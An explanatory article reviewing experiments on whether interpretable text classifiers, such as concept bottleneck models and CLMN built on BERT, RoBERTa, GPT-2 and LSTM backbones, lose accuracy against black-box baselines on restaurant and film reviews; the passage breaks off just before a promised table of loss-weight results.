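# Can Interpretable Language Models Match Black-Box Accuracy? The Experimental Record

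## The question and how it is tested

An interpretable language model is a neural network for text designed so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. Most neural networks are black boxes. They turn a sentence into long lists of numbers, multiply those lists by millions of learned weights and output a label or a next word, and nobody can tell from the numbers why they produced that output. In an interpretable network, the prediction passes through something people can read: a set of named concepts such as "food" and "service", a short excerpt of the text, a sum of contributions from single words, or a comparison with similar training examples. This requirement restricts what the network can compute, so it may reduce accuracy. Researchers have tested whether it does, and by how much, mostly on classification tasks, such as predicting a reviewer's star rating from the review.

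### Backbones and fine-tuning

Researchers usually build an interpretable text model by adding a readable part to an existing network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers that carry information about the words and their context). This existing network is called the backbone, and four backbones recur in the experiments.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, processes text one word at a time and updates a memory cell that can carry information from early words to later ones. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a Transformer. Each of its layers recomputes every word's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of the other words, both left and right. RoBERTa (2019) keeps nearly the same architecture but was trained longer and with larger batches of text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a Transformer that uses only the preceding words, because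 it is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The base versions of BERT and GPT-2 both have 12 layers and represent each token with 768 numbers, according to *CLMN* (Yang, 2025), a paper on concept-based text classifiers.

These models are small and old. The base versions of BERT and GPT-2 each have a little over a hundred million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a current commercial system. Researchers used them for the controlled comparisons partly because they are quick to train. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) trained all four backbones with and without a layer of concepts. Each run took between 5 and 40 minutes, which made it practical to average six runs per score.

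BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 come pretrained on large collections of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, an encoder *f* turns the text *x* into a vector *z*, and a predictor *g* turns *z* into a label *y*. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of *f* and *g* together to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Freezing the encoder and training only the predictor takes less computation, but Tan and colleagues dropped that option because it scored markedly worse. The black-box baseline is a backbone with its encoder and predictor fine-tuned together and no interpretable part.

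### Accuracy, macro F1 and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when one class dominates. For example, if 90 of 100 reviews are positive, a model that labels every review positive has 90% accuracy, even though it identifies none of the negative reviews.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision *P* is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall *R* is the share of that class's examples that the model labels correctly. The class's F1 score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so small classes count as much as large ones. The model that labels every review positive has an F1 of about 0.95 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

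Classification scores do not suit a model that generates text. For that, researchers use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token over a test text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text and split it into the same tokens.

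### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Another way to get an explanation is to leave the black box as it is and analyse it after training. LIME, for example, fits a simple model that imitates the black box on inputs close to the one being explained. Saliency maps mark which parts of an input most influenced the prediction. Such methods do not reduce accuracy, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) points out, because the network that makes the predictions has not changed.

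Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its 2019 journal date) that an explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which 10%. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the model may mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data.

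A model that is interpretable by design avoids the problem if its prediction passes through the part people can read, because the explanation is then the computation itself. This kind of model might lose accuracy, since its builders have changed how it predicts.

### The dispute over a trade-off

Many people believe that readable models predict worse, because they have to be simpler and simpler models fit complicated data less well. In particle physics, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, who wrote of neural networks that "generically we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability". Rudin reprinted a well-known picture of the idea from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the American military research agency. The picture shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but its axes have no units and nobody had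 generated it from data.

Her own claim, narrower than the slogan it became, was that a trade-off is not *necessary*, and that the belief in one is in that sense a myth. She applied it chiefly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for a person's age and number of missed payments. On such data, she wrote, there is often no significant difference between deep networks and much simpler classifiers once someone has prepared the columns well. Part of her explanation is that many different models are often equally accurate on the same dataset, and some of them may be readable.

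One of Rudin's cases compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a three-line rule list. The two had similar error rates in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that best balances errors against length. The comparison is limited evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

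Her other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and improved the predictions by more than that. The grid records included free-text trouble tickets, but the best predictors were sparse models built on features the team had constructed. Only one example, image classifiers with a layer of prototypes, involves networks that must learn their own features from raw input. She described these classifiers as "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from.

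Later work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models over 20 tabular datasets and 68,500 model runs, and found no strict trade-off. An additive model's prediction is a sum of separate curves that a person can plot and inspect. Among the exceptions is a result in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where a black box reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. Unlike Rudin, the paper leans towards keeping the accurate black box and explaining it afterwards, since this loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

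It is unclear whether this carries over to language. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and co-authors, makes the broader claim that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, even on fixed datasets. But an appendix to Rudin's earlier paper names images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect performance, because the data are pixels and sound files with no meaningful columns. Text is arguably closer to images and speech than to a credit file, because a single word means little without its context, which the backbone is there to work out.

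*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design" and reports interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) found that less interpretable models were generally more accurate at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. VADER, a fixed word list with rules, got 25% to 32% of ratings right, logistic regression on weighted word counts got 48% to 54%, and BERT got 54% to 56%. On office products, however, logistic regression with BERT's sentiment score as an extra input reached 59%, three points above BERT alone.

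That study also shows why it is hard to infer a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy from a list of models. Its BERT had already been fine-tuned on product reviews, relevant training data that the other models lacked. But when a neural network with two hidden layers and logistic regression were trained on the same data, using identical word counts, the network won in three categories and lost in the fourth, always by less than two percentage points. The results are not enough to tell whether BERT's lead came from its opacity, its pretraining or the extra reviews.

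### What a matched comparison holds fixed

A matched comparison isolates the effect of interpretability on accuracy by using two models that differ only in the interpretable part. Both have the same backbone, learn from the same examples with the same labels, and get equal computing time for training. Their builders also put equal effort into tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. The accuracy gap is the interpretable model's accuracy minus that of its black-box baseline, in percentage points. If the baseline scores 70% and the interpretable model 68.5%, the gap is −1.5 points.

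Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions, and the failures can make the accuracy gap look larger or smaller than it is. Using an outdated interpretable model makes the gap look larger. Rudin questioned whether it was fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. In the experiments on language backbones, the more common risk is making the interpretable model look better than it is.

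Unequal labels can cause this. A concept-based classifier usually trains on extra annotations that its baseline does not get, such as whether each review praises the food. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on restaurant reviews, an LSTM with concept labels scored 56.47%, while the plain LSTM scored 40.57%. The extra labels may account for some or all of that gain of almost 16 points.

A weak baseline has the same effect. Rudin observed that an algorithm's settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm, and that journals and conferences reward large gains, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rival. The plain LSTM just mentioned may be an example. It trailed BERT by 18 points of macro F1, whereas the LSTM in *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) trailed BERT by only 10 on the same set of reviews. This is only weak evidence,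 because the two groups built their LSTMs differently and may not have computed macro F1 in the same way, since BERT scores about 79 in one paper and 70 in the other.

In some models, the readable part does not decide the output. Such a model can match its baseline perfectly, but the match does not show how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable, because the prediction bypasses the readable part. Yang's BERT model has a side path like this around its concepts. Its final output is right 69.26% of the time, almost the same as plain BERT, but the logical rules it gives as its reasoning are right only 65.35% of the time when they predict on their own.

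## Concept bottlenecks on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before a network makes its prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern image networks. One of its models estimated ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, from knee X-rays, then computed an arthritis grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist could read the estimates, change one and see how the grade changed. Tan and colleagues applied the design to text, testing four backbones on two datasets, which gives eight accuracy gaps.

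### The two sets of reviews

A concept bottleneck needs training examples labeled with both the answer to the task and the value of every concept. Few text datasets have both labels, but CEBaB does. To build it, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that only one aspect of the meal changed. This gave 15,089 texts in all. Five workers judged whether each text was positive, negative or "unknown" (no opinion expressed) about the food, service, ambiance and noise. Five workers also gave each text an overall rating of one to five stars, which the models have to predict.

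The four aspects strongly affect the star rating. Rewriting a review to describe the food as good instead of bad raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average. The same change raised it by 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. CEBaB is a favourable test for a bottleneck because the concepts contain much of the information needed to predict the rating. Tan and colleagues used the small version of the training set, which keeps one text from each family of rewrites. They had 1,755 reviews for training, 1,673 for tuning and 1,685 for testing.

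Their other dataset is a set of IMDB film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. Two master's students labelled each review for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and a third person settled disagreements. Tan and colleagues deliberately kept the dataset small, with 100 reviews for training, 50 for tuning and 50 for testing.

### From text to concepts to stars

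Tan and colleagues insert a layer *p* between the encoder *f* and the predictor *g*. The encoder maps the text *x* to a representation *z*, *p* maps *z* to concepts *c*, and *g* predicts the label *y* from *c*.

The backbone computes a vector for every token and pools these into the single vector *z*. For each concept, the layer *p* takes one weighted sum of the numbers in *z* and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the concept's activation. A low activation means a negative opinion, a high one a positive opinion, and one in the middle means unknown. On CEBaB, the whole review has now shrunk to four numbers. The predictor *g* then computes a score for each star rating:

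score(*y*) = *b*(*y*) + Σ *w*(*y*, *k*) · *a*(*k*)

Here *a*(*k*) is the activation of concept *k*, *w*(*y*, *k*) is the weight of that concept for rating *y*, and *b*(*y*) is a constant. The model predicts the rating with the highest score. The explanation consists of each concept's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its activation.

The CEBaB paper gives a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Its labels are positive for food and ambiance, negative for service and unknown for noise, and its rating is four stars. The table shows the last step for this review for two of the five ratings. The activations and weights are invented to show the arithmetic.

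| Concept | Activation | Weight for 4 stars | Contribution | Weight for 5 stars | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| Ambiance | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Service | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Constant | | | −2.00 | | −4.00 |
| Score | | | 1.00 | | 0.50 |

The model therefore predicts four stars. If the waiter had been friendly and the service activation 0.9, the scores would have been 1.40 for four stars and 2.10 for five, so the model would have predicted five. A reader can see that the rude waiter lowered the predicted rating by one star.

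The explanation covers only this last step, so we still cannot see how BERT got from the words "rude waiter" to a service activation of 0.1.

### Three ways to train the concept layer

The model has to get both the stars and the concepts right. Joint training pursues both goals at once by minimising a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

*L* = CE(*g*(*p*(*f*(*x*))), *y*) + γ · CE(*p*(*f*(*x*)), *c*)

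The first term penalises wrong ratings, and the second, weighted by γ, penalises wrong concepts. At γ = 0, nothing in training makes the narrow layer's activations match the concepts they are named after, so the model is a black box.

Koh and colleagues also described two ways of training the parts separately. In independent training, the encoder and concept layer learn to predict the human concept labels, while the predictor learns to turn those same labels into ratings. At test time the predictor receives estimated concepts instead, including errors that were absent from its training data. Sequential training fixes this mismatch by training the encoder and concept layer first and then training the predictor on their estimates, so the predictor can adjust to their errors.

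Tan and colleagues found that joint training scored higher than independent or sequential training on both ratings and concepts, and used it for all their later experiments. They said that the three strategies perform similarly in image models. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, that is true for knee X-rays but not for identifying 200 species of bird, where joint training got 19.9% of birds wrong, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training.

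A drawback of joint training, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), is that concepts drift from their intended meanings. This causes leakage, where concept values carry information about more than the concepts they are named for. Leakage is possible in Tan and colleagues' design because the predictor receives the exact activations, not just "positive", "negative" or "unknown". For example, activations of 0.10 and 0.15 for service might both count as negative, but the predictor could use the difference between them as information about the price. Leakage can occur even when concept accuracy (how often the predicted concept values agree with the labels) is high.

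The results are also sensitive to γ. Tan and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 1.0 and reported the most effective results, marking 0.5 as the best value. The black-box baseline has no such setting, so the bottleneck models got slightly more tuning. *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same first author, again preferred joint training but used a γ of 5.0 and credited that value to the earlier paper. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to test which value works.

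### Scores on the original reviews

The table gives the results on the human-labelled data. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Data and backbone | Black-box accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy | Accuracy gap | Change in macro F1 | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, LSTM | 40.57 | 56.47 | +15.90 | +7.15 | 86.46 |
| CEBaB, GPT-2 | 66.69 | 64.04 | −2.65 | +0.50 | 92.14 |
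| CEBaB, BERT | 68.75 | 67.27 | −1.48 | +0.53 | 93.65 |
| CEBaB, RoBERTa | 71.36 | 70.98 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 96.12 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 68.25 | 68.50 | +0.25 | +2.03 | 72.50 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | 71.67 | 70.05 | −1.62 | +2.00 | 80.60 |
| IMDB, BERT | 80.50 | 77.42 | −3.08 | −3.83 | 80.20 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 84.10 | 82.33 | −1.77 | −2.37 | 86.70 |

Every pretrained backbone lost between 0.38 and 3.08 points of accuracy on each dataset. On CEBaB, the backbones that predicted the concepts better lost less accuracy, but there are only three cases, and the pattern does not recur on IMDB.

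The losses are small when counted in reviews. RoBERTa's gap on CEBaB is about 6 reviews out of 1,685, and GPT-2's is about 45. In the IMDB test set, a single review changes the score by two points, so every gap there is smaller than two reviews and could easily be due to chance. Averaging each score over six runs reduces the effect of noise in training. On *CBM NLP*, the web page for their code, Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that setting the random seed does not seem to fix the network's starting weights, and they recommend several runs "to get good scores".

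With the bottleneck, GPT-2 and BERT have higher macro F1 on CEBaB but lower accuracy. This can happen because macro F1 counts all five ratings equally, so a few more correct answers on a rare rating can outweigh a larger loss on a common one. Still, a gain of half a point in macro F1 is weak evidence that the bottleneck helped. The macro F1 scores also look odd, since they are 9 to 20 points above accuracy for every model on CEBaB. Abraham and colleagues reported a lower macro F1 for BERT, close to the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' BERT.

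The concept scores are good. Always guessing each concept's most common value would give about 58% accuracy on CEBaB and 44% on IMDB.

### Why the LSTM improved

Tan and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from the LSTM, writing that it suggests the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in concept learning "is not necessary, as opposed to the prevailing view". Tan, Cheng and colleagues repeated the inference in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 summary published after the original work won a best-paper award.

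The LSTM is a doubtful counterexample to the claim that interpretability must reduce accuracy, because the baseline it beat was weak and trained with fewer labels. Both versions trained on 1,755 star ratings, but the bottleneck LSTM also had 7,020 concept labels, four for each review. Even with these extra labels, it was 12 points less accurate than plain BERT.

Extra labels plausibly matter more to an LSTM than to the other backbones. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had learned a great deal about language from pretraining, whereas this LSTM started with only pretrained word vectors. When Abraham and colleagues trained their own LSTM without concept labels, enlarging the training set from 1,755 to 11,728 texts raised its macro F1 from 0.60 to 0.68. BERT and GPT-2 gained only 0.03 from the same increase, and RoBERTa gained 0.05. An LSTM short of training signal can evidently improve a lot without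 becoming more interpretable.

A multitask model would separate the extra supervision from the architecture. This is the same backbone with two outputs side by side: one predicts the concepts and the other predicts the rating directly from *z*. It learns from the concept labels, but its prediction does not have to pass through them. With this model, the accuracy gap splits into two parts:

accuracy gap = (multitask − black-box baseline) + (bottleneck − multitask)

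The first bracket is the effect of the extra labels, and the second is the effect of forcing the prediction through the concepts. Koh and colleagues ran this control on images and also trained a model with a narrow layer but no concept labels. Lower is better in both columns of the table. The knee scores are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Birds, error | Knee X-rays, error |
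|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Narrow layer, no concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask: concept labels, no bottleneck | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |

On birds, the bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate than the narrow network without concept labels, which Koh and colleagues treated as their standard model. But the labels alone improved accuracy by 1.3 points, so the bottleneck itself lowered it by 3.7. On knees, the bottleneck beat the standard model, but about 70% of that improvement also appeared in the multitask model, so most of it came from the extra labels.

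Tan and colleagues' results include no multitask model, so they don't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the labels. If a multitask LSTM also scored about 56% on CEBaB, the gain would be due to the labels and the bottleneck would not have lowered accuracy, but if it scored 60%, the bottleneck would have lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. The same uncertainty affects the pretrained backbones, whose true losses may be larger than the table suggests.

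### A larger loss on the same reviews

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024) found a much bigger gap on CEBaB in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*. Their black box scored 88.80% and their linear concept bottleneck scored 71.43%, a gap of −17.37 points. Their scores are higher than Tan and colleagues' because they predicted two or three classes of sentiment instead of five ratings. The bottleneck's accuracy also varied more across five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.71 points against 0.75 for the black box. On a set of drug reviews, the gap was −29.06 points.

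The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. De Santis and colleagues used the language model Mixtral 8x7B as a backbone without fine-tuning it, so it could not adapt to the concepts. They also gave each concept a yes-or-no value, which makes it hard to tell bad service from service the reviewer never mentioned. But missing information doesn't explain all of the loss, because accuracy on CEBaB rose to 83.01% when they replaced the linear predictor with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the linear predictor or its training.

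They closed the gap with concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number. This model scored 89.60%, slightly above the black box. But De Santis and colleagues point out that the individual numbers in such a vector have no clear meaning, so a linear predictor that uses them is no longer readable.

### Concept labels from ChatGPT

Tan and colleagues tried to reduce the loss while keeping one number per concept. Since human concept labels are expensive, they used ChatGPT (GPT-4) to generate more. They showed it the human concepts and asked what else matters in judging a restaurant or a film. This added six restaurant concepts, such as price and waiting time, and four film concepts, such as directing. They then gave ChatGPT three human-labelled examples and had it label reviews as positive, negative or unknown on each concept. This let the researchers add 2,000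 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 1,000 more IMDB reviews to the training data.

ChatGPT's new labels were often wrong. On CEBaB, they matched the human labels 69% of the time for ambiance and 78% to 79% for the other three concepts. On IMDB, their accuracy ranged from 60.5% for emotional arousal to 73% for acting.

To limit the damage, Tan and colleagues used concept-level MixUp, which trains the model on blends of two reviews *i* and *j*:

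*z* = λ*z*(*i*) + (1 − λ)*z*(*j*), and likewise for the concept labels *c* and the task label *y*

They draw λ at random but keep it at 0.5 or above, so review *i* always makes up at least half of the blend. With λ = 0.8, if review *i* is labelled as praising the service and the other review as criticising it, the blend's service label is 80% positive and 20% negative. Blending reduces the influence of any single wrong label and teaches the model to change its predictions gradually between examples.

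The table shows the accuracy gaps on the enlarged data. The black-box baselines trained on the same reviews, but only on the task labels.

| Backbone | CEBaB, no MixUp | CEBaB, MixUp | IMDB, no MixUp | IMDB, MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +11.20 | +16.33 | +2.52 | +3.85 |
| GPT-2 | −3.69 | −1.72 | −0.79 | +0.25 |
| BERT | −3.58 | −1.23 | −1.27 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −3.27 | −0.24 | −0.68 | +0.56 |

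On CEBaB, which already had enough human labels, adding the noisy ones directly made the bottleneck versions of the pretrained models fall further behind their baselines. MixUp recovered 2 to 3 points, which left the gaps only slightly smaller than with human labels alone. The noisy labels helped more on IMDB. With over a thousand training reviews instead of 100, all the models improved greatly, and the bottleneck versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa overtook their baselines.

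These two small wins do not come from matched comparisons. MixUp blends the task labels as well as the concept labels, which might have helped an ordinary classifier too, but Tan and colleagues did not report a baseline trained with it. The concept scores on the enlarged data also call for caution, because the added reviews have no human concept labels and a model can score well on them by reproducing ChatGPT's mistakes.

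### Correcting concepts at test time

A concept bottleneck lets a person correct the model while it is in use. If the model misclassifies what a review says about the service, the user can overwrite the activation for service, and the predictor will recompute the rating. An ordinary classifier has no separate activation for service that the user could change. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiment, replacing two of the ten estimated signs with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

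Tan and colleagues tested the effect of correcting concepts on the enlarged CEBaB data. To mark a concept as negative, unknown or positive, they set its activation to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts. When they set concepts at random instead, accuracy fell, though it fell less with MixUp, and two wrong changes did little harm.

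One example is a four-star bakery review that warns of a huge line at lunchtime. The model marked waiting time as unknown despite the complaint and predicted five stars. Changing waiting time to negative and waiting area to positive, to match ChatGPT's labels, lowered the prediction to four. A person then changed waiting area back to unknown because ChatGPT had mislabelled it, and the prediction stayed at four.

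Accuracy after human correction is not comparable with a black box's accuracy, because the person supplies information that the black box never gets. Tan and colleagues note in the follow-up paper that the correction does not change the backbone, which will repeat its error on the same input.

Correction also depends on each activation representing the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with a very low weight on the concepts, and replacing its concept estimates with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. They expected a related problem in models that add a direct route from the input to the output, because that route may carry its own information about a concept, which correcting the concept's value would not change.

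## CLMN: equal accuracy with a path around the concepts

Tan and colleagues' bottleneck reduces each restaurant review to a few numbers, and every pretrained backbone lost some accuracy with it on CEBaB. Yang tried to avoid this loss by also keeping the original text vector. The resulting model, the Concept Language Model Network (CLMN), makes two predictions for each review. The final prediction uses both the text vector and the concepts, while the other comes from human-readable logical rules about the concepts.

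### Concept embeddings

CLMN represents concepts by vectors, as De Santis and colleagues did to close their gap on CEBaB. It starts from the vector *z* that the backbone computes for the review. For each concept *s*, one layer turns *z* into a vector *C*⁺(*s*), which stands for the concept being present, and another turns it into *C*⁻(*s*), which stands for its absence. A scoring function estimates the probability *p*(*s*) that the concept is present, and the model mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

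*e*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) · *C*⁺(*s*) + (1 − *p*(*s*)) · *C*⁻(*s*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.9 for good food, *C*⁺ is (1.0, 0.2) and *C*⁻ is (0, 0.6). The food embedding is (0.90, 0.24), though real embeddings are longer. Both *C*⁺ and *C*⁻ depend on the text, so two reviews with the same probability of good food will usually have different food embeddings. This difference can carry any information in the review that helps predict the stars. The user sees a separate concept layer, which gives the probability that each concept is positive, negative or unknown.

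For the final output, CLMN places the text vector and all the concept embeddings end to end and passes them through one more layer:

*h* = ReLU(*W*[*z*, *e*] + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a last linear layer turns *h* into a score for each star rating. Yang treats the embeddings as an addition to the original features, and this step doesn't require the network to use the embeddings. If training set every weight on *e* to zero, the model would be an ordinary classifier and could still match its black-box baseline.

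### Rules in fuzzy logic

In fuzzy logic a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. "Not *a*" has the value 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" has the value *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" has the value *a* + *b* − *ab*. Yang illustrates this with the rule that an object is an apple if it is round and not red, or if it is crisp. For an apple that is 0.4 red, 1.0 round and 0.7 crisp, "round and not red" comes to 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the whole rule comes to 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.88. Because these values change smoothly, a network can learn such rules by the same gradual adjustment that trains its other weights.

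CLMN's rule layer uses a variant in which "and" takes the smallest value and "or" the largest. For each rating and each concept, two small networks read the concept's embedding. One outputs a polarity, which is high if the concept favours that rating, and the other outputs a relevance. The score for a rating is

score = min over all concepts of max(1 − polarity, relevance)

Oddly, this formula lets a concept with little relevance severely limit the score for a rating. A concept with a polarity of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1, for example, contributes max(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1, which caps the score at 0.1.

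The rule model that De Santis and colleagues tested on CEBaB avoids this. A relevant concept must have the value specified in the rule, and an irrelevant one is ignored. For the rule "good food and not good service", a food value of 0.9 and a service value of 0.2 give min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8. A reader can repeat this calculation because it uses the predicted concept values directly, whereas in Yang's formula those values affect the result only through the embeddings.

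### Two outputs, two accuracy gaps

Yang trained the four backbones on a version of the enlarged CEBaB data, with added Yelp reviews and concept labels from ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Backbone | Black-box baseline | Final output | Gap | Rule-based output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.49 | 69.26 | −0.23 | 65.35 | −4.14 |
| RoBERTa | 71.21 | 71.56 | +0.35 | 64.68 | −6.53 |
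| GPT-2 | 63.39 | 63.60 | +0.21 | 62.72 | −0.67 |
| LSTM | 47.54 | 47.19 | −0.35 | 38.08 | −9.46 |

The gaps for the final output average almost exactly zero. They show that a backbone can learn to label concepts and produce rules without getting worse at predicting star ratings, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a prediction readable.

The rule-based gaps bear much more directly on that question. All four are losses, averaging 5.2 points. GPT-2 lost the least, and its rules had a slightly higher macro F1 than its baseline (75.76% against 75.39%).

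Yang interprets the 3.91-point accuracy gap between BERT's two outputs as a sign that the concepts cannot fully explain some of the ratings, and recommends using the final output to predict and the rules to explain. The rules may then explain a different rating from the one the user receives. Given these accuracies, the two outputs could agree on as many as 96% of the reviews or as few as 35%, and Yang does not report the figure. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes after training applies here, although CLMN produces both the explanation and the prediction in one network.

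### The claim to beat earlier concept models

Yang writes that CLMN outperforms existing concept-based methods in accuracy and explanation quality, but none of the paper's tables includes such a method. The obvious one to compare against is the strict bottleneck that Tan and colleagues trained with MixUp on their enlarged CEBaB data.

| Backbone | Bottleneck with MixUp | CLMN final output | CLMN rules | Concept accuracy, MixUp | Concept accuracy, CLMN |
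|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.58 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 94.43 | 85.85 |
| RoBERTa | 72.88 | 71.56 | 64.68 | 96.30 | 87.52 |
| GPT-2 | 65.54 | 63.60 | 62.72 | 93.58 | 87.12 |
| LSTM | 59.67 | 47.19 | 38.08 | 88.75 | 75.65 |

The older model scores higher in every row, even against CLMN's final output. The comparison is rough, however, because the two papers may have split the data differently. Tan and colleagues added 500 Yelp reviews for tuning and another 500 for testing, while Yang gives no split sizes. The baseline scores also differ. Plain BERT scored 71.81% in the older experiment and 69.49% in the newer one, and GPT-2 scored 67.26% and 63.39%.

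Comparing each model with its own baseline is fairer. By that standard, CLMN's final output does better than the MixUp bottleneck on all three pretrained backbones. With BERT, for example, CLMN's final output is 0.23 points below its baseline, while the MixUp bottleneck is 1.23 points below its own. But CLMN's rules do better than the bottleneck only on GPT-2. The claim of higher accuracy therefore has some support for the final output, which can bypass the concepts, but very little for the rules, which people can read.

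The LSTM gained 16 points from concept labels in Tan and colleagues' experiment but nothing in Yang's. One possible reason is that Yang's LSTM hardly learned the concepts. It predicted them with 75.65% accuracy, while always guessing each concept's most common value, usually "unknown", would be right about 73% of the time in the older version of the data.

### Side paths and leakage

A side path is any route that carries information to the output around the readable part of a model. In CLMN, the side path is the direct connection from the text vector to the final layer. Leakage, by contrast, occurs inside the concept values.

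Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C* be a concept's true label, *Ĉ* the model's representation of it and *Y* the answer to the task. The concept leaks information about the task if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

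That is, the model's version of "service" predicts the star rating better than the true service label does. A concept can also leak information about another concept, and replacing *Y* with the other concept's label turns the same inequality into a test for this.

A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in several image models as how much more information about the task the predicted concepts carry than their true values do. A plain bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a model with concept embeddings scored 0.0982. A third model scored only 0.0017 because it used a side path to predict the label from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run.

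One way to test for leakage, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses, is to shuffle the concepts among the training examples so that they no longer match the inputs. A model that still predicts well must be getting its information from something other than what the concepts mean. Yang ran a similar check without presenting it as one, by training CLMN with different weights on its losses. The total loss is

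*L* = *L*(final output) + α₁ · *L*(concepts) + α₂ · *L*(rules)

The standard setting is α₁ = 100 and α₂ = 10. The table shows the BERT version's results when one or both weights were zero.

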